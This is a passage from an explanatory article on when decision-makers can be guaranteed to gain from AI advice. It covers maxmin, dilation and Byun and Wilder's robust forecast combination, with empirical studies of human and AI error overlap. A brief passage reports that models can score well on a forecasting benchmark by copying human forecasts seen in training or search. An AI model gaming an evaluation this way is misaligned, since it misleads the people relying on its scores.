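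In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis explained part of the apparent paradox by arguing that dilation reveals uncertainty that already existed. The decision-maker knew the probability of yes, but she never knew the probability of "yes, and the AI says yes". Her precise figure of 1/2 did not show this ignorance, which became apparent only when she received the message. This seems right as an account of her beliefs, but it does not explain why she should give up a bet worth 0.1 to her under every distribution in her set.

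### Committing to a rule in advance

A simple reply to the argument rejects the premise that she cannot bind herself. She can write down the rule "accept whatever the AI says" and follow it, and then hearing the AI does not make her worse off. An organisation might bind itself with a fixed protocol, or by placing the bet before anyone opens the AI's report.

The difficulty arises when the AI's answer is no, because she must then keep a bet that she may have only a 10% chance of winning and that her own criterion now favours dropping. Grünwald and Halpern argue that this need not be a real inconsistency. They describe maxmin as a game against an imaginary bookie who picks the worst distribution for her. If the bookie must choose before the message arrives, the complete rule is optimal and remains so afterwards. If the bookie chooses after seeing the message, she should apply maxmin after seeing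 it too. The message may then help the bookie more than it helps her, so she can be better off without it.

The version with the early choice seems to describe most AI advice better, because a system's accuracy on a class of questions does not change when its answer appears. But the other version can be realistic when someone else controls the stakes. Suppose the person offering the bet knows the AI's true accuracy, sees its message first, and only then decides whether to make the offer. If q is 0.2, he offers the bet only after a yes, and she loses 0.2 on average each time she accepts. If q is 0.9, he offers it only after a no, and she loses 0.3 on average. A standing commitment to accept would then be a mistake, and she would be right to refuse after either message.

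Grünwald and Halpern give a related argument for ignoring information. A person who ignores the message and acts on the known odds gets exactly the average payoff she expects, whatever the true distribution, so she can't overestimate her own performance. This holds only if the payoff depends on the state and her action alone, and not also on the message.

They would rather commit to the complete rule or ignore the message than apply maxmin after receiving it. Seidenfeld, however, treats the gap between the two procedures as a problem for maxmin as a whole, and the statistician Thomas Augustin finds "sound arguments for both". Switching to regret would not remove the gap, since Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that regret-based rules chosen before and after seeing the data also differ in general.

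### Restricting the set

Another reply keeps maxmin and conditioning but limits which uncertainty sets she may have. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition called rectangularity. A set is rectangular if it contains every joint distribution that combines one of its possible distributions of messages with any of its possible probabilities of the state given each message, chosen separately for each message. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with a rectangular set, any rule that is maxmin after each message is also maxmin beforehand, whatever the payoffs. She therefore has no reason to pay to avoid the message.

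The set in the betting example is not rectangular. It contains an AI whose yes is right 20% of the time and an AI whose no is right 90% of the time, but no AI with both properties. To make the set rectangular, she has to let the accuracy of a yes and the accuracy of a no vary separately between 0.2 and 0.9. The probability that the answer is yes is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 under the least favourable combination and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 under the most favourable. She now refuses the bet before hearing any advice, since she could lose 0.25 on average. Her choices are consistent, but only because she has discarded her knowledge that the answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

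This is a serious drawback when she knows the overall odds. Rectangularity fits better when she doesn't know them and her doubts about each message are separate, for example because different parts of a system produce the positive and negative findings.

Even without dilation, ignoring the advice can have a better worst case than acting on it. If the AI's accuracy q lay between 0.55 and 0.9, neither message would dilate the probability of yes, and she would accept the bet after a yes and refuse it after a no. At q = 0.55 this earns 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.4) = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 she would earn by always accepting, so she would still prefer to ignore the advice. Acting on it would have a better worst case only if she could be sure that q was above 0.6.

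In a version of the Monty Hall game, neither ignoring the message nor conditioning on it gives the right rule. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely. The player picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and the player doesn't know how he chooses. The best complete rule is always to switch, which wins two thirds of the time however the host chooses. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching. Always switching is still best, but a player who ignores the open door now stays with door 1. A player who applies maxmin after the door opens switches only about half the time, and so wins about half the time.

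### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian critics say that someone who uses maxmin acts as if she were certain of the worst case. This is almost literally true in the two-confidence example. If she knows only that q is between 0.45 and 0.85, she acts like a Bayesian who is sure that the AI is right about half the time, and favourable evidence doesn't change her decision until it rules out the bottom of the range. If q could only be 0.45 or 0.85, a Bayesian would ignore the AI only if she thought 0.45 was at least 75% likely.

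Grünwald and Halpern prove a general form of the claim, that every maxmin rule is also the best rule for some single distribution, an average of distributions in the set that is as unfavourable to her as possible. That distribution depends on the decision she faces, so it can't be her considered opinion of the AI. It can also change with the message. In the betting example, refusing makes sense after a yes for someone who thinks the AI is right at most 40% of the time, and after a no for someone who thinks it is right at least 60% of the time.

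Wasserman and Seidenfeld found this kind of shift unacceptable. They proved that dilation always leads to violations of the principle that a person should reject a bet now if she would reject it by some margin after every possible message.

The critics also deny that maxmin is cautious in the ordinary sense. Suppose a funder must choose between a safe project and a long shot without knowing which of two scenarios holds. In the worse scenario, the safe project yields 9 for certain, and the long shot has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000, an expected value of 10. In the better scenario, the safe project yields 50 for certain, and the long shot has a 1% chance of yielding 1,100, an expected value of 11. Under maxmin she chooses the long shot, because its lowest expected value is 10 and the safe project's is 9, even though the long shot fails 99% of the time in either scenario. Maxmin protects her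 against not knowing the scenario, but not against risks whose odds she knows. A Bayesian would say that if failure is that bad, she should reflect this in the payoffs she assigns, which requires no special decision rule.

Defenders of maxmin can accept much of this and still defend the rule. Grünwald and Halpern say that people who use it need not believe in an adversary. They know only that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, and they prepare for the worst because they have no basis for a more precise judgment. The result is not always pessimistic, either. In the original Monty Hall problem, maxmin leads to the usual advice to switch without the assumption people normally use to derive it, that the host chooses at random between two goats.

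The comparison with Bayesian updating also depends on how she would choose her prior. Good's theorem assures her of a gain by her own probabilities, but many people adopt a prior because it is convenient. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which someone must predict an event with probability 1/2. The loss is 1.4 for a false yes and 1 for a false no. She also sees a signal, which is unrelated to the event, and has four past cases to learn from. With a uniform prior over the possible relations between signal and event, chance patterns in those four cases lead her to predict yes about 35% of the time, and her expected loss is about 14% higher than if she had ignored the signal. If the signal had instead predicted the event perfectly, the same prior would have led her to the right answer every time, while ignoring the signal would have led to an average loss of 0.5 per prediction. The example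 supports ignoring new advice only for someone who worries more about the 14% increase than about missing a perfect signal.

The dispute about the two-confidence decision-maker is over whether avoiding a possible loss of 5 points matters more to her than a possible gain of 15.

### Do people follow maxmin?

Maxmin is appealing partly because it seems to explain how people behave. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer betting on an urn with known contents to betting on one with unknown contents. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) used a version with 49 white and 51 red balls in one urn, and 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportions in the other. A correct bet on white, green or yellow paid $10. Someone with a single probability for green would never choose white, because green or yellow must have a probability of at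 least 50%. Under maxmin, white can be the best of the three, because its chance of winning is known to be 49%, while the chance for either green or yellow could be as low as zero.

Kuzmics and colleagues then added free information. Each of 27 participants would see two random draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn before betting, and had to write down in advance which bet they wanted after each possible pair. A person who applies maxmin to every possible mix of balls would always bet on the colour of the first draw, or always on the colour of the second. If the share of green balls is ω, either strategy wins with probability ω² + (1 − ω)², which is never below 1/2.

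This rule has the same worst case as tossing a coin between green and yellow, because the draws are worthless when the mix is even, but the rule does better than the coin at every other mix. So when a message may be worthless, ignoring it is a maxmin rule but not always the only one.

Only three participants chose a rule of this kind. Eighteen of the 27 (67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 83%) chose rules that no standard theory of ambiguity aversion allows, because another available rule was better for every mix of balls, except possibly when all the balls were the same colour. The most popular rule was to bet on the colour drawn if both draws agreed and on white if they differed. The sample is small, and the task was harder than Ellsberg's. Still, participants avoided the unknown urn about as often as people do in his original experiment, even though maxmin gave them no reason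 to. This is evidence against maxmin as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't change the case for using maxmin as a guarantee.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

A compromise that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives some weight to the best case as well. Under alpha-maxmin, she scores each rule by

α × (its lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected payoff)

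and picks the rule with the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much she dislikes ambiguity. At α = 1 this is ordinary maxmin, and at α = 0 she looks only at the best case.

In the two-confidence example with q between 0.45 and 0.85, deferring when unsure scores 0.675α + 0.875(1 − α), or 0.875 − 0.2α. The baseline scores 0.725 for every α, so she defers if α is below 0.75. At α = 0.5, deferring scores 0.775, and she defers even though she may end up 5 points below the baseline. The same loss is possible whenever she gives the best case enough weight to use the advice, so she no longer has a guarantee.

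The compromise also requires her to choose α, and the log doesn't help with that any more than it helps her choose a prior. She can also still make different choices before and after seeing the message. In the betting example, the weighted probability of yes after the AI says no is 0.1α + 0.8(1 − α), which is below the price of 0.4 whenever α is above 4/7. With any such α, she refuses the bet after a no, even though she would have committed to keeping it before seeing the message.

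*Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026) is the registration of an experiment that will test whether people behave this way with AI advice. Participants will estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI system's estimate and then revise their own, and they will be paid for accuracy. One group will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, another that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and a control group will read nothing about accuracy. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true value.

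Someone who takes the midpoint of the range should treat the two statements alike. Alpha-maxmin scores the range as 95 − 30α, which equals 80 only if α is 0.5. People who dislike ambiguity should therefore rely less on the AI when they read the range, and people who like ambiguity should rely on it more. Nguyen will measure reliance by how far participants move from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two, and will measure attitudes to ambiguity separately with bets on urns.

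The plan is to recruit 300 people, with 125 in each of the two groups that read about accuracy and 50 in the control group. The registration, dated 31 August 2026, lists an end date of 31 December and no results. If the effect is as large as the theory implies under Nguyen's assumptions, the experiment has an 85% chance of detecting it. That chance falls to 62% if errors in measuring people's attitudes weaken the effect as much as Nguyen considers possible, so a null result, according to the registration, should not be read as evidence that the effect does not exist.

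## How human and AI errors must relate for a gain to be guaranteed

To be sure of a gain, a decision-maker has to rule out the possibility that the AI's advice is worthless to her. Knowing that the AI is accurate isn't enough, because it may only repeat what she already knows. For numerical forecasts, Byun and Wilder work out what she must know about the AI's accuracy and about how its errors relate to hers.

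### The model

Suppose a person forecasts the effect θ of each of many proposed experiments. Effects are measured as deviations from the average and scaled so that θ has variance 1. Her forecast is x, the AI's is y, and θ, x and y are jointly normally distributed. She reports a number d, and her loss is the squared error (d − θ)².

A covariance matrix then describes the whole joint distribution. It lists the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. A positive covariance means the two tend to be high together. In Byun and Wilder's model, she knows every entry except the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth.

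The model also assumes that she has already corrected her own forecast for any tendency to exaggerate or understate, so x is the best forecast she can make alone. Her forecast's covariance with the truth then equals its variance, and the baseline is simply to report x. The following numbers serve as an example:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Variance of the truth θ | 1 |
| Variance of her forecast x, and its covariance with the truth | 0.5 |
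| Variance of the AI's forecast y | 1 |
| Covariance between the two forecasts | 0.2 |
| Covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth | between 0.3 and 0.6 |

Her baseline has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Byun and Wilder prove that she only needs to consider rules that take a weighted sum of the two forecasts. Whatever the AI's quality, the expected truth given both forecasts is such a sum, so any other component in her rule would be unrelated to the truth and only add noise.

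### Using only what the AI adds

In the example, she expects the AI's forecast to be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times her own, so the residual AI signal is

r = y − 0.4x.

When her forecast is 0.5, she expects the AI's to be 0.2. If it is, the residual is zero and she has learnt nothing. If the AI also forecasts 0.5, the residual is 0.3, which is a reason to raise her forecast slightly above 0.5 even though the two forecasts agree.

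Skipping the subtraction can make her forecast worse. If the covariance of the AI's forecast y with the truth is 0.3, the truth is on average 0.3 higher when y is one unit higher, so she might add 0.3y to her own forecast. This counts the shared part twice and raises her mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.53. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the related mistake of correlation neglect, in which people treat their own information and the AI's as independent. In that model, overlap makes the AI's information less valuable even to someone who allows for it, and double counting adds a further loss.

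Suppose she reports x + br, where b is a coefficient she must choose. Her mean squared error then changes by

b² Var(r) − 2b Cov(r, θ).

Adjusting her forecast by b times r adds b² Var(r) to her expected squared error, however good the AI is, and subtracts 2b Cov(r, θ). In the example, Var(r) is 0.92 and Cov(r, θ) is s − 0.2, where s is the AI's unknown covariance with the truth. Since s − 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the best coefficient for a known s, (s − 0.2) / 0.92, ranges from 0.109 to 0.435.

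Byun and Wilder's robust rule uses the lowest of these values. The table compares it with bolder choices.

| Coefficient on the residual | Best if s is | Reduction in error if s = 0.3 | Reduction in error if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.109 | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| 0.272 | 0.45 | −0.014 | 0.149 |
| 0.435 | 0.6 | −0.087 | 0.174 |

With a coefficient of 0.109, her mean squared error falls from 0.5 by at least 0.011, as long as 0.3 is the lowest possible value of s. If s is 0.6, it falls by 0.076. If she had known s was 0.6, she could have reduced it by 0.174, so she loses more than half of the possible gain by not knowing s. Planning for the middle of the range would get her most of that gain if s were 0.6, but she would do worse than the baseline if s were 0.3.

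Any coefficient above 0 and below 0.217 guarantees some gain. The value 0.109 guarantees the most, which also makes it the maxmin choice.

### The conditions for a guarantee

Byun and Wilder state their conditions in terms of errors. They define her error as how far her forecast, x, lies above or below the forecast she would make on average for effects of the same true size. They define the AI's error the same way.

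A gain is provably guaranteed if the AI's covariance with the truth exceeds some positive minimum and its errors are not positively correlated with the human forecaster's. If the AI tends to be too low when the forecaster is too high, a low residual is a sign that she should lower her forecast.

The second assumption isn't necessary. In the example, the covariance between the errors is 0.2 − 0.5s, which is −0.1 if s is 0.6 but +0.05 if s is 0.3. So she has a guaranteed gain even though the errors may be positively correlated.

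Their Proposition 3.6 gives the exact condition for a guarantee from adding a positive multiple of the AI's forecast. Let δ be the lowest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ the highest possible covariance between the errors. The condition is

γ < δ × Var(x | θ) / Var(x),

where Var(x | θ) is the variance of her error. The fraction is therefore the share of the variation in her forecast that is error. In the example it is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the condition is 0.05 < 0.15, which holds. The proposition also gives a guaranteed improvement equal to the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's forecast, or 0.10² / 1 = 0.010.

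This figure is slightly below the 0.011 in the table because the proposition adds a multiple of y to x and leaves the weight on x at 1. The rule based on the residual also slightly lowers the weight on x, so it divides the same squared gap by 0.92 instead of 1.

Byun and Wilder interpret the condition to mean that when human and AI errors are positively correlated, the AI must be better or the human worse for a gain to be guaranteed. They see this as a move towards automation, since the AI becomes worth using mainly because the human is weak.

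### A simpler form of the condition

Byun and Wilder don't simplify the condition further, but in their model it reduces to comparing two numbers. The derivation uses two identities from their proofs. Below, c is the known covariance between the two forecasts, and κ is Var(x) / Var(θ).

1. The covariance between the errors is c − κs. It is highest when s is lowest, so γ = c − κδ.
2. The share of her forecast's variance that is error is Var(x | θ) / Var(x) = 1 − κ.
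3. Substituting both into the condition gives c − κδ < δ − κδ, which is the same as δ > c.

So the AI forecast's lowest possible covariance with the truth must exceed its known covariance with her own forecast, as 0.3 exceeds 0.2 in the example. For experiments where the AI's forecast is one unit higher, her own forecasts are on average 0.2 higher, and she must be sure that the true effects are on average more than 0.2 higher.

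This form shows that the two assumptions in the earlier result are not really separate. If c is positive, s is above c whenever the errors aren't positively correlated. If c is zero or negative, any positive s is above it.

Byun and Wilder say that to justify using the AI, someone must at least believe that its forecasts have a positive covariance with the truth. The reduced condition is stricter than that whenever the AI's forecasts resemble her own. An AI whose forecast is 0.4x plus random noise has a covariance of 0.2 with the truth, but its residual is pure noise. She must be able to rule out this AI, which is the worthless advisor in the maxmin argument.

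She could also guarantee a gain if she knew that s was between 0 and 0.1, by subtracting part of the residual. The AI would then share so many of her errors that a high AI forecast would be a sign that hers was too high. Proposition 3.6 doesn't cover this case because it allows only positive coefficients. If she can either add or subtract part of the residual, a gain is guaranteed when c lies strictly outside the range of possible values of s. If she knew s exactly, it would only need to differ from c.

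The higher the correlation between her errors and the AI's, the more certain she must be about the AI. In one set of Byun and Wilder's simulations, the human and the AI receive equally noisy signals, with as much noise as there is variation in the truth. If the errors have correlation ρ, the reduced condition requires her to be sure that s, the AI's covariance with the truth, is more than (1 + ρ) / 2 of its actual value. This threshold is 50% for uncorrelated errors, 90% for a correlation of 0.8, and 25% for a correlation of −0.5.

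In the simulations, likewise, the robust rule gains most when the errors are negatively correlated and gains little as the correlation approaches 1. But the simulations don't quite test a guarantee under ignorance, because Byun and Wilder set the coefficient by estimating the relevant covariance from 500 cases with known outcomes and halving it. In the theory, the decision maker has no outcomes and must assume a minimum. Byun and Wilder also expect guarantees to be harder to obtain if she is unsure of other entries in the matrix, such as the overlap itself.

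### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions based on a forecast are about whether to act. In Byun and Wilder's version, a decision-maker can invest in a project at a cost between 0 and 1, and receives 1 if its quality θ reaches a fixed threshold. She should invest when the probability of success is at least equal to the cost.

It is no longer enough to know that a positive AI residual raises her expected θ, because the AI's information also makes her less uncertain. If her expected θ is still below the threshold, lower uncertainty can make success less likely, because success requires θ to exceed her forecast by enough to reach the threshold.

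To deal with this, the robust rule uses bounds on the probability of success that hold for every distribution in the set. She starts from the cautious forecast x + br. She can calculate a lower bound when the residual is positive and the cautious forecast is above the threshold, and an upper bound when the residual is negative and the cautious forecast is below it. She invests if the lower bound is at least the cost, declines if the upper bound is at most the cost, and otherwise does what she would have done alone. Whenever the rule changes her decision, the new decision is at least as good under every distribution in the set, so her expected payoff is never lower than the baseline. It is higher whenever the best coefficient on the residual is above the cautious one.

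Suppose the covariances are the same as in the example, the threshold is 0 and investing costs 0.3. Without the AI, she invests if her forecast is above −0.37. For instance, when her forecast is −0.3, she puts the probability of success at 34% and invests. If the AI then forecasts −1.2, the upper bound is 28%, so she declines. If it forecasts −0.6, the upper bound is 31%, so she still invests.

The rule overturns a refusal much less readily. When her forecast is −0.4, she puts the probability of success at 29% and declines. The rule reverses this only if the cautious forecast reaches 0. That requires a residual of about 3.7, which is almost four standard deviations above what she expected from the AI. This is stricter than the guarantee requires. If the AI forecasts 1.34, the residual is 1.5, and the probability of success is at least 37% for every s between 0.3 and 0.6. Investing is then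 better under every distribution she considers possible, but she still declines under Byun and Wilder's rule. A rule that used the lowest probability over the whole range of s would capture this gain.

The same condition as before determines whether the rule can ever overrule her. If the AI's covariance with the truth might be as low as its covariance with her forecast, the cautious coefficient is zero, and no residual is large enough for the rule to overrule her.

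### Forecasts that are not normally distributed

Byun and Wilder extend the squared-error result to cases where each forecast is an increasing function of the truth, not necessarily linear, plus an error. The AI's average forecast must rise by at least k for each unit increase in the truth, at every level of the truth. The errors must be independent of the truth, and the AI's average error must not rise as the human's error rises.

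The residual is then the AI's forecast minus the average AI forecast for cases where she forecasts x. Its covariance with the truth is at least k times the variance in the truth that her forecast leaves unexplained. If k is 0.3 and the unexplained variance is 0.5, the covariance is at least 0.15, and she can again choose a coefficient small enough to guarantee a gain.

Probability forecasts of yes-or-no events fit these assumptions badly. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the errors a forecaster can make usually depend on whether the event happens.

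The reduced condition is easier to extend beyond normal distributions. Squared error depends only on variances and covariances, so the formula for the change in her loss holds for distributions of any shape, provided her forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the truth averages x in the cases where she forecasts x. If δ is also above c, adding the cautious multiple of the residual guarantees the same reduction in error, including for probability forecasts. The converse does require normality, because with other distributions a nonlinear rule might gain even when δ is below c.

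### Tests on real forecasts

Byun and Wilder looked for suitable error patterns in two datasets. The first was ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events and statistics. They took 7,383 human forecasts on 181 of its questions and compared them with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5. The second covered 43 survey experiments run from 2016 to 2022 through the programme Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences. For these, they compared human forecasts of the effect sizes with forecasts by the smaller GPT-5-mini.

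They also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. In some prompts, they asked the model to predict the human error and overcorrect for it, in either one step or two. In others, they told it to produce errors negatively correlated with people's, to make a deliberately contrarian forecast, or to reason differently from its own first attempt. On ForecastBench alone, they also tried telling the model to reason differently from a human forecaster or to disregard the background information. In total, they tested 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

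The correlation changed from positive to negative only with the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. The table compares that prompt with the ordinary one. The baseline is the error of the human forecasts after the best rescaling, and the last column shows the robust combination of human and AI.

| Dataset and prompt | Error correlation | AI alone | Human baseline | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
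| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The gains over the human baseline are less than 1% on ForecastBench. On the survey experiments, they are about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one. The contrarian prompt made GPT-5-mini a worse forecaster but a better complement to the human forecasts, as the theory predicts when errors become negatively correlated. Byun and Wilder attribute the small gain to the human forecasts being much more accurate than the model's. They conclude that developers may have to train models to complement people, because prompting is unreliable.

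The ForecastBench figures may be unreliable. Before rescaling, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.121 for the general public. Oddly, GPT-5 also became much more accurate when Byun and Wilder asked it for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Both the high human error and GPT-5's improvement could arise if forecasts and outcomes were mismatched or partly reversed in the data, which Byun and Wilder do not discuss. The rescaled human score of 0.154 looks more plausible.

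High error correlations on yes-or-no questions are also less damaging than they look. Byun and Wilder's prompts define an error as the gap between forecast and outcome, and if their correlations use the same definition, both errors include the outcome. When an event happens, no probability forecast can be too high, so the two errors can't have opposite signs.

The covariances in the reduced condition are a better guide to whether a gain is possible than the raw error correlation. Suppose two forecasters each answer either 80% or 20%, and each is on the right side of 50% in 80% of cases. Yes and no are equally common, and the forecasters make their mistakes independently. Their errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, still have a correlation of 0.64. But one forecaster could reduce her mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.118 by using the other's forecasts, because those forecasts have a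 covariance of 0.09 with the outcome and only 0.032 with her own.

Byun and Wilder also tested whether the relation between human and AI forecasts learned on some topics could be used on another. They fitted a weighted sum of the two forecasts on all topics but one, applied it to the remaining topic, and compared it with a weighted sum fitted on that topic. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the transferred weights had an error of 0.0029, against 0.0005 for the topic's own weights. For experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, the errors were 0.020 and 0.013. On other topics the transferred weights did about as well as the topic's own, and for ForecastBench questions about prices they did better, with an error of 0.18 against 0.34. A minimum for s that holds on one topic may therefore not hold on another.

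### Newer evidence on overlapping errors

Models newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini exist, and some later measurements show less overlap with human errors. The studies use different measures, and none reports the minimum covariance that the guarantee requires.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market where traders bet real money on yes-or-no events. The models could search the web but did not see the prices. The researchers correlated the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction. This avoids the problem with signed errors, since the correlation between error sizes is zero in the example with two independent forecasters. Across 150 markets, each at five points in time, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, with 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.34 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

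A low correlation alone isn't enough, since the model with the lowest one, Intellect-3, was also among the least accurate. The value of a disagreement also depended on the market price. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the market in 81% of 68 cases where the price was close to 50%, but in only 20% of 81 cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%. Someone relying on market prices might therefore be able to assume a useful minimum for s on open questions, but not on questions that look settled. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so these figures are only suggestive.

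An AI that is less accurate than people can still improve their forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a forecasting system that was slightly less accurate than market prices on a set of heavily traded markets. A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either the system or the prices alone. On another set, where the system was better than the market, adding the market price made its forecasts worse. The researchers chose the weights using known outcomes, so the result shows that the system had useful information the prices lacked, but not how to choose the weights before outcomes are known.

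Human and AI mistakes overlap moderately on multiple-choice and judgement tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI system's plan was unsafe or its statements deceptive. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, compared with about 22% if their mistakes had been independent. On held-out items, the correlation between human and AI mistakes was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

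Models also made similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation arises because these are signed errors on yes-or-no questions, measured against the same outcome for every model. Even so, a second model will probably add less than its accuracy suggests for someone who has already consulted one.

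Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of the Metaculus community across five topics. The correlation was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones, but with so few topics, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

Some of the overlap may come from models having read human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that these forecasts can appear in a model's training data or search results, and that a model can score well on ForecastBench by copying them. Copying might make an AI more accurate, but it also raises the AI's covariance with the human forecast, and the AI's covariance with the truth has to exceed that higher value.

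*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) shows that making AI forecasts more like people's can make them less accurate. Language models forecast companies' earnings per share, and 41% of their forecasts fell within the range of professional analysts' forecasts. When the researchers anchored the models to the analysts' consensus, the proportion rose to 60%, but the forecasts moved further from the earnings the companies later reported. The anchored forecasts are probably less useful to someone who already has the analysts' forecasts.

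People's errors can also become more like the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 21% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, compared with 37% for people without assistance. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned participants at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a good reason for a decision-maker to write down her own forecast, x, before she looks at the AI's, because Byun and Wilder's guarantee assumes she already knows how x relates to the truth.

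## When each source's accuracy is known but their overlap is not

Byun and Wilder's guarantee requires a known covariance between the human and AI forecasts. Someone who has never answered the same questions as the AI may know how often each of them is right, but not whether they make the same mistakes. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) derives the rules with the highest worst-case payoff across all joint distributions that fit what the decision-maker knows about each source alone.

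### Two symptoms and one treatment

In the paper's main example, a health agency is writing a guideline for a new treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and treating a patient is worth 30 if the patient has Covid and −20 if the patient has flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same patients.

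Treating everyone with a cough earns 0.5 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever earns 0.5 × (0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Both figures hold regardless of how often the two symptoms occur together.

A guideline that uses both symptoms might do better. If the symptoms are independent within each disease, the best guideline is to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which earns 8.75. But if all the patients with neither symptom have flu, the same guideline can earn as little as 7.5.

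No guideline guarantees more than 8.5. The following 1,000 patients fit everything the agency knows:

| Symptoms | Covid patients | Flu patients | Total payoff from treating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 250 | 50 | 6,500 |
| Cough and fever | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Fever, no cough | 50 | 250 | −3,500 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agency that knew these numbers would treat only the patients with a cough and would earn 8.5 per patient. Fever adds nothing here even when the numbers are known, so an agency that doesn't know them can't be sure of gaining from it.

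De Oliveira and colleagues prove that in every problem with two states and two actions, using the best single source and ignoring the rest gives the highest worst-case payoff.

A guideline's payoff is 15c − 10f, where c is the share of Covid patients it treats and f is the share of flu patients it treats. The cough guideline gives the pair (0.9, 0.5) and the no-fever guideline gives (0.5, 0.1). There is always some joint distribution, such as the one in the table, under which every possible guideline gives a weighted average of pairs that the agency could reach with one symptom at a time. The payoff from a weighted average can't exceed the highest of the payoffs that go into it, so under this distribution no guideline has a payoff above 8.5, which is the payoff from the cough guideline.

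If every signal can occur in every state and one source is strictly the best, any rule that makes real use of another source has a lower worst case than using the best source alone.

### More actions and more states

Suppose the agency also has a flu treatment, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, and that the payoffs add up if a patient gets both treatments. Deciding both treatments by cough yields 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, and so does deciding both by fever. Deciding the Covid treatment by cough and the flu treatment by fever yields 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. The 17 is guaranteed because each treatment's payoff depends on only one symptom. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no guideline guarantees more.

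They then add a third symptom, headache, which 72% of Covid patients and 28% of flu patients have. Headache is worth 8 for each treatment, or 16 in total, so it is the best single source for the pair. But the agency can ignore it, because cough is better for one treatment and fever for the other. Likewise, an AI that is worse than a person overall can be worth consulting if it is better at one part of the decision.

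The 17-point guideline gives no treatment to patients with neither symptom, although giving them both treatments would earn 10 points whichever disease they had. This flaw doesn't lower the guideline's worst-case score, because the worst case includes no such patients. A rule can therefore have the highest possible worst-case score and still be dominated, meaning that another rule never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. It is worth checking whether a rule can be improved in this way before adopting it.

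When the decision is a single choice among several options, de Oliveira and colleagues break it into steps. Suppose the agency must pick a conservative, intermediate or aggressive treatment, worth 0, 30 and 50 to a Covid patient and 0, −20 and −50 to a flu patient. It can ask of each step up whether the step is worth taking, and which symptom answers that best:

| Step | Change for Covid | Change for flu | Worth using cough | Worth using fever |
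|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative to intermediate | +30 | −20 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Intermediate to aggressive | +20 | −30 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Using either symptom alone guarantees 10, while using cough for the lower step and fever for the upper step guarantees 12. Under the second rule, patients with a cough but no fever get the aggressive treatment, those with a fever but no cough get the conservative one, and those with both get the intermediate one.

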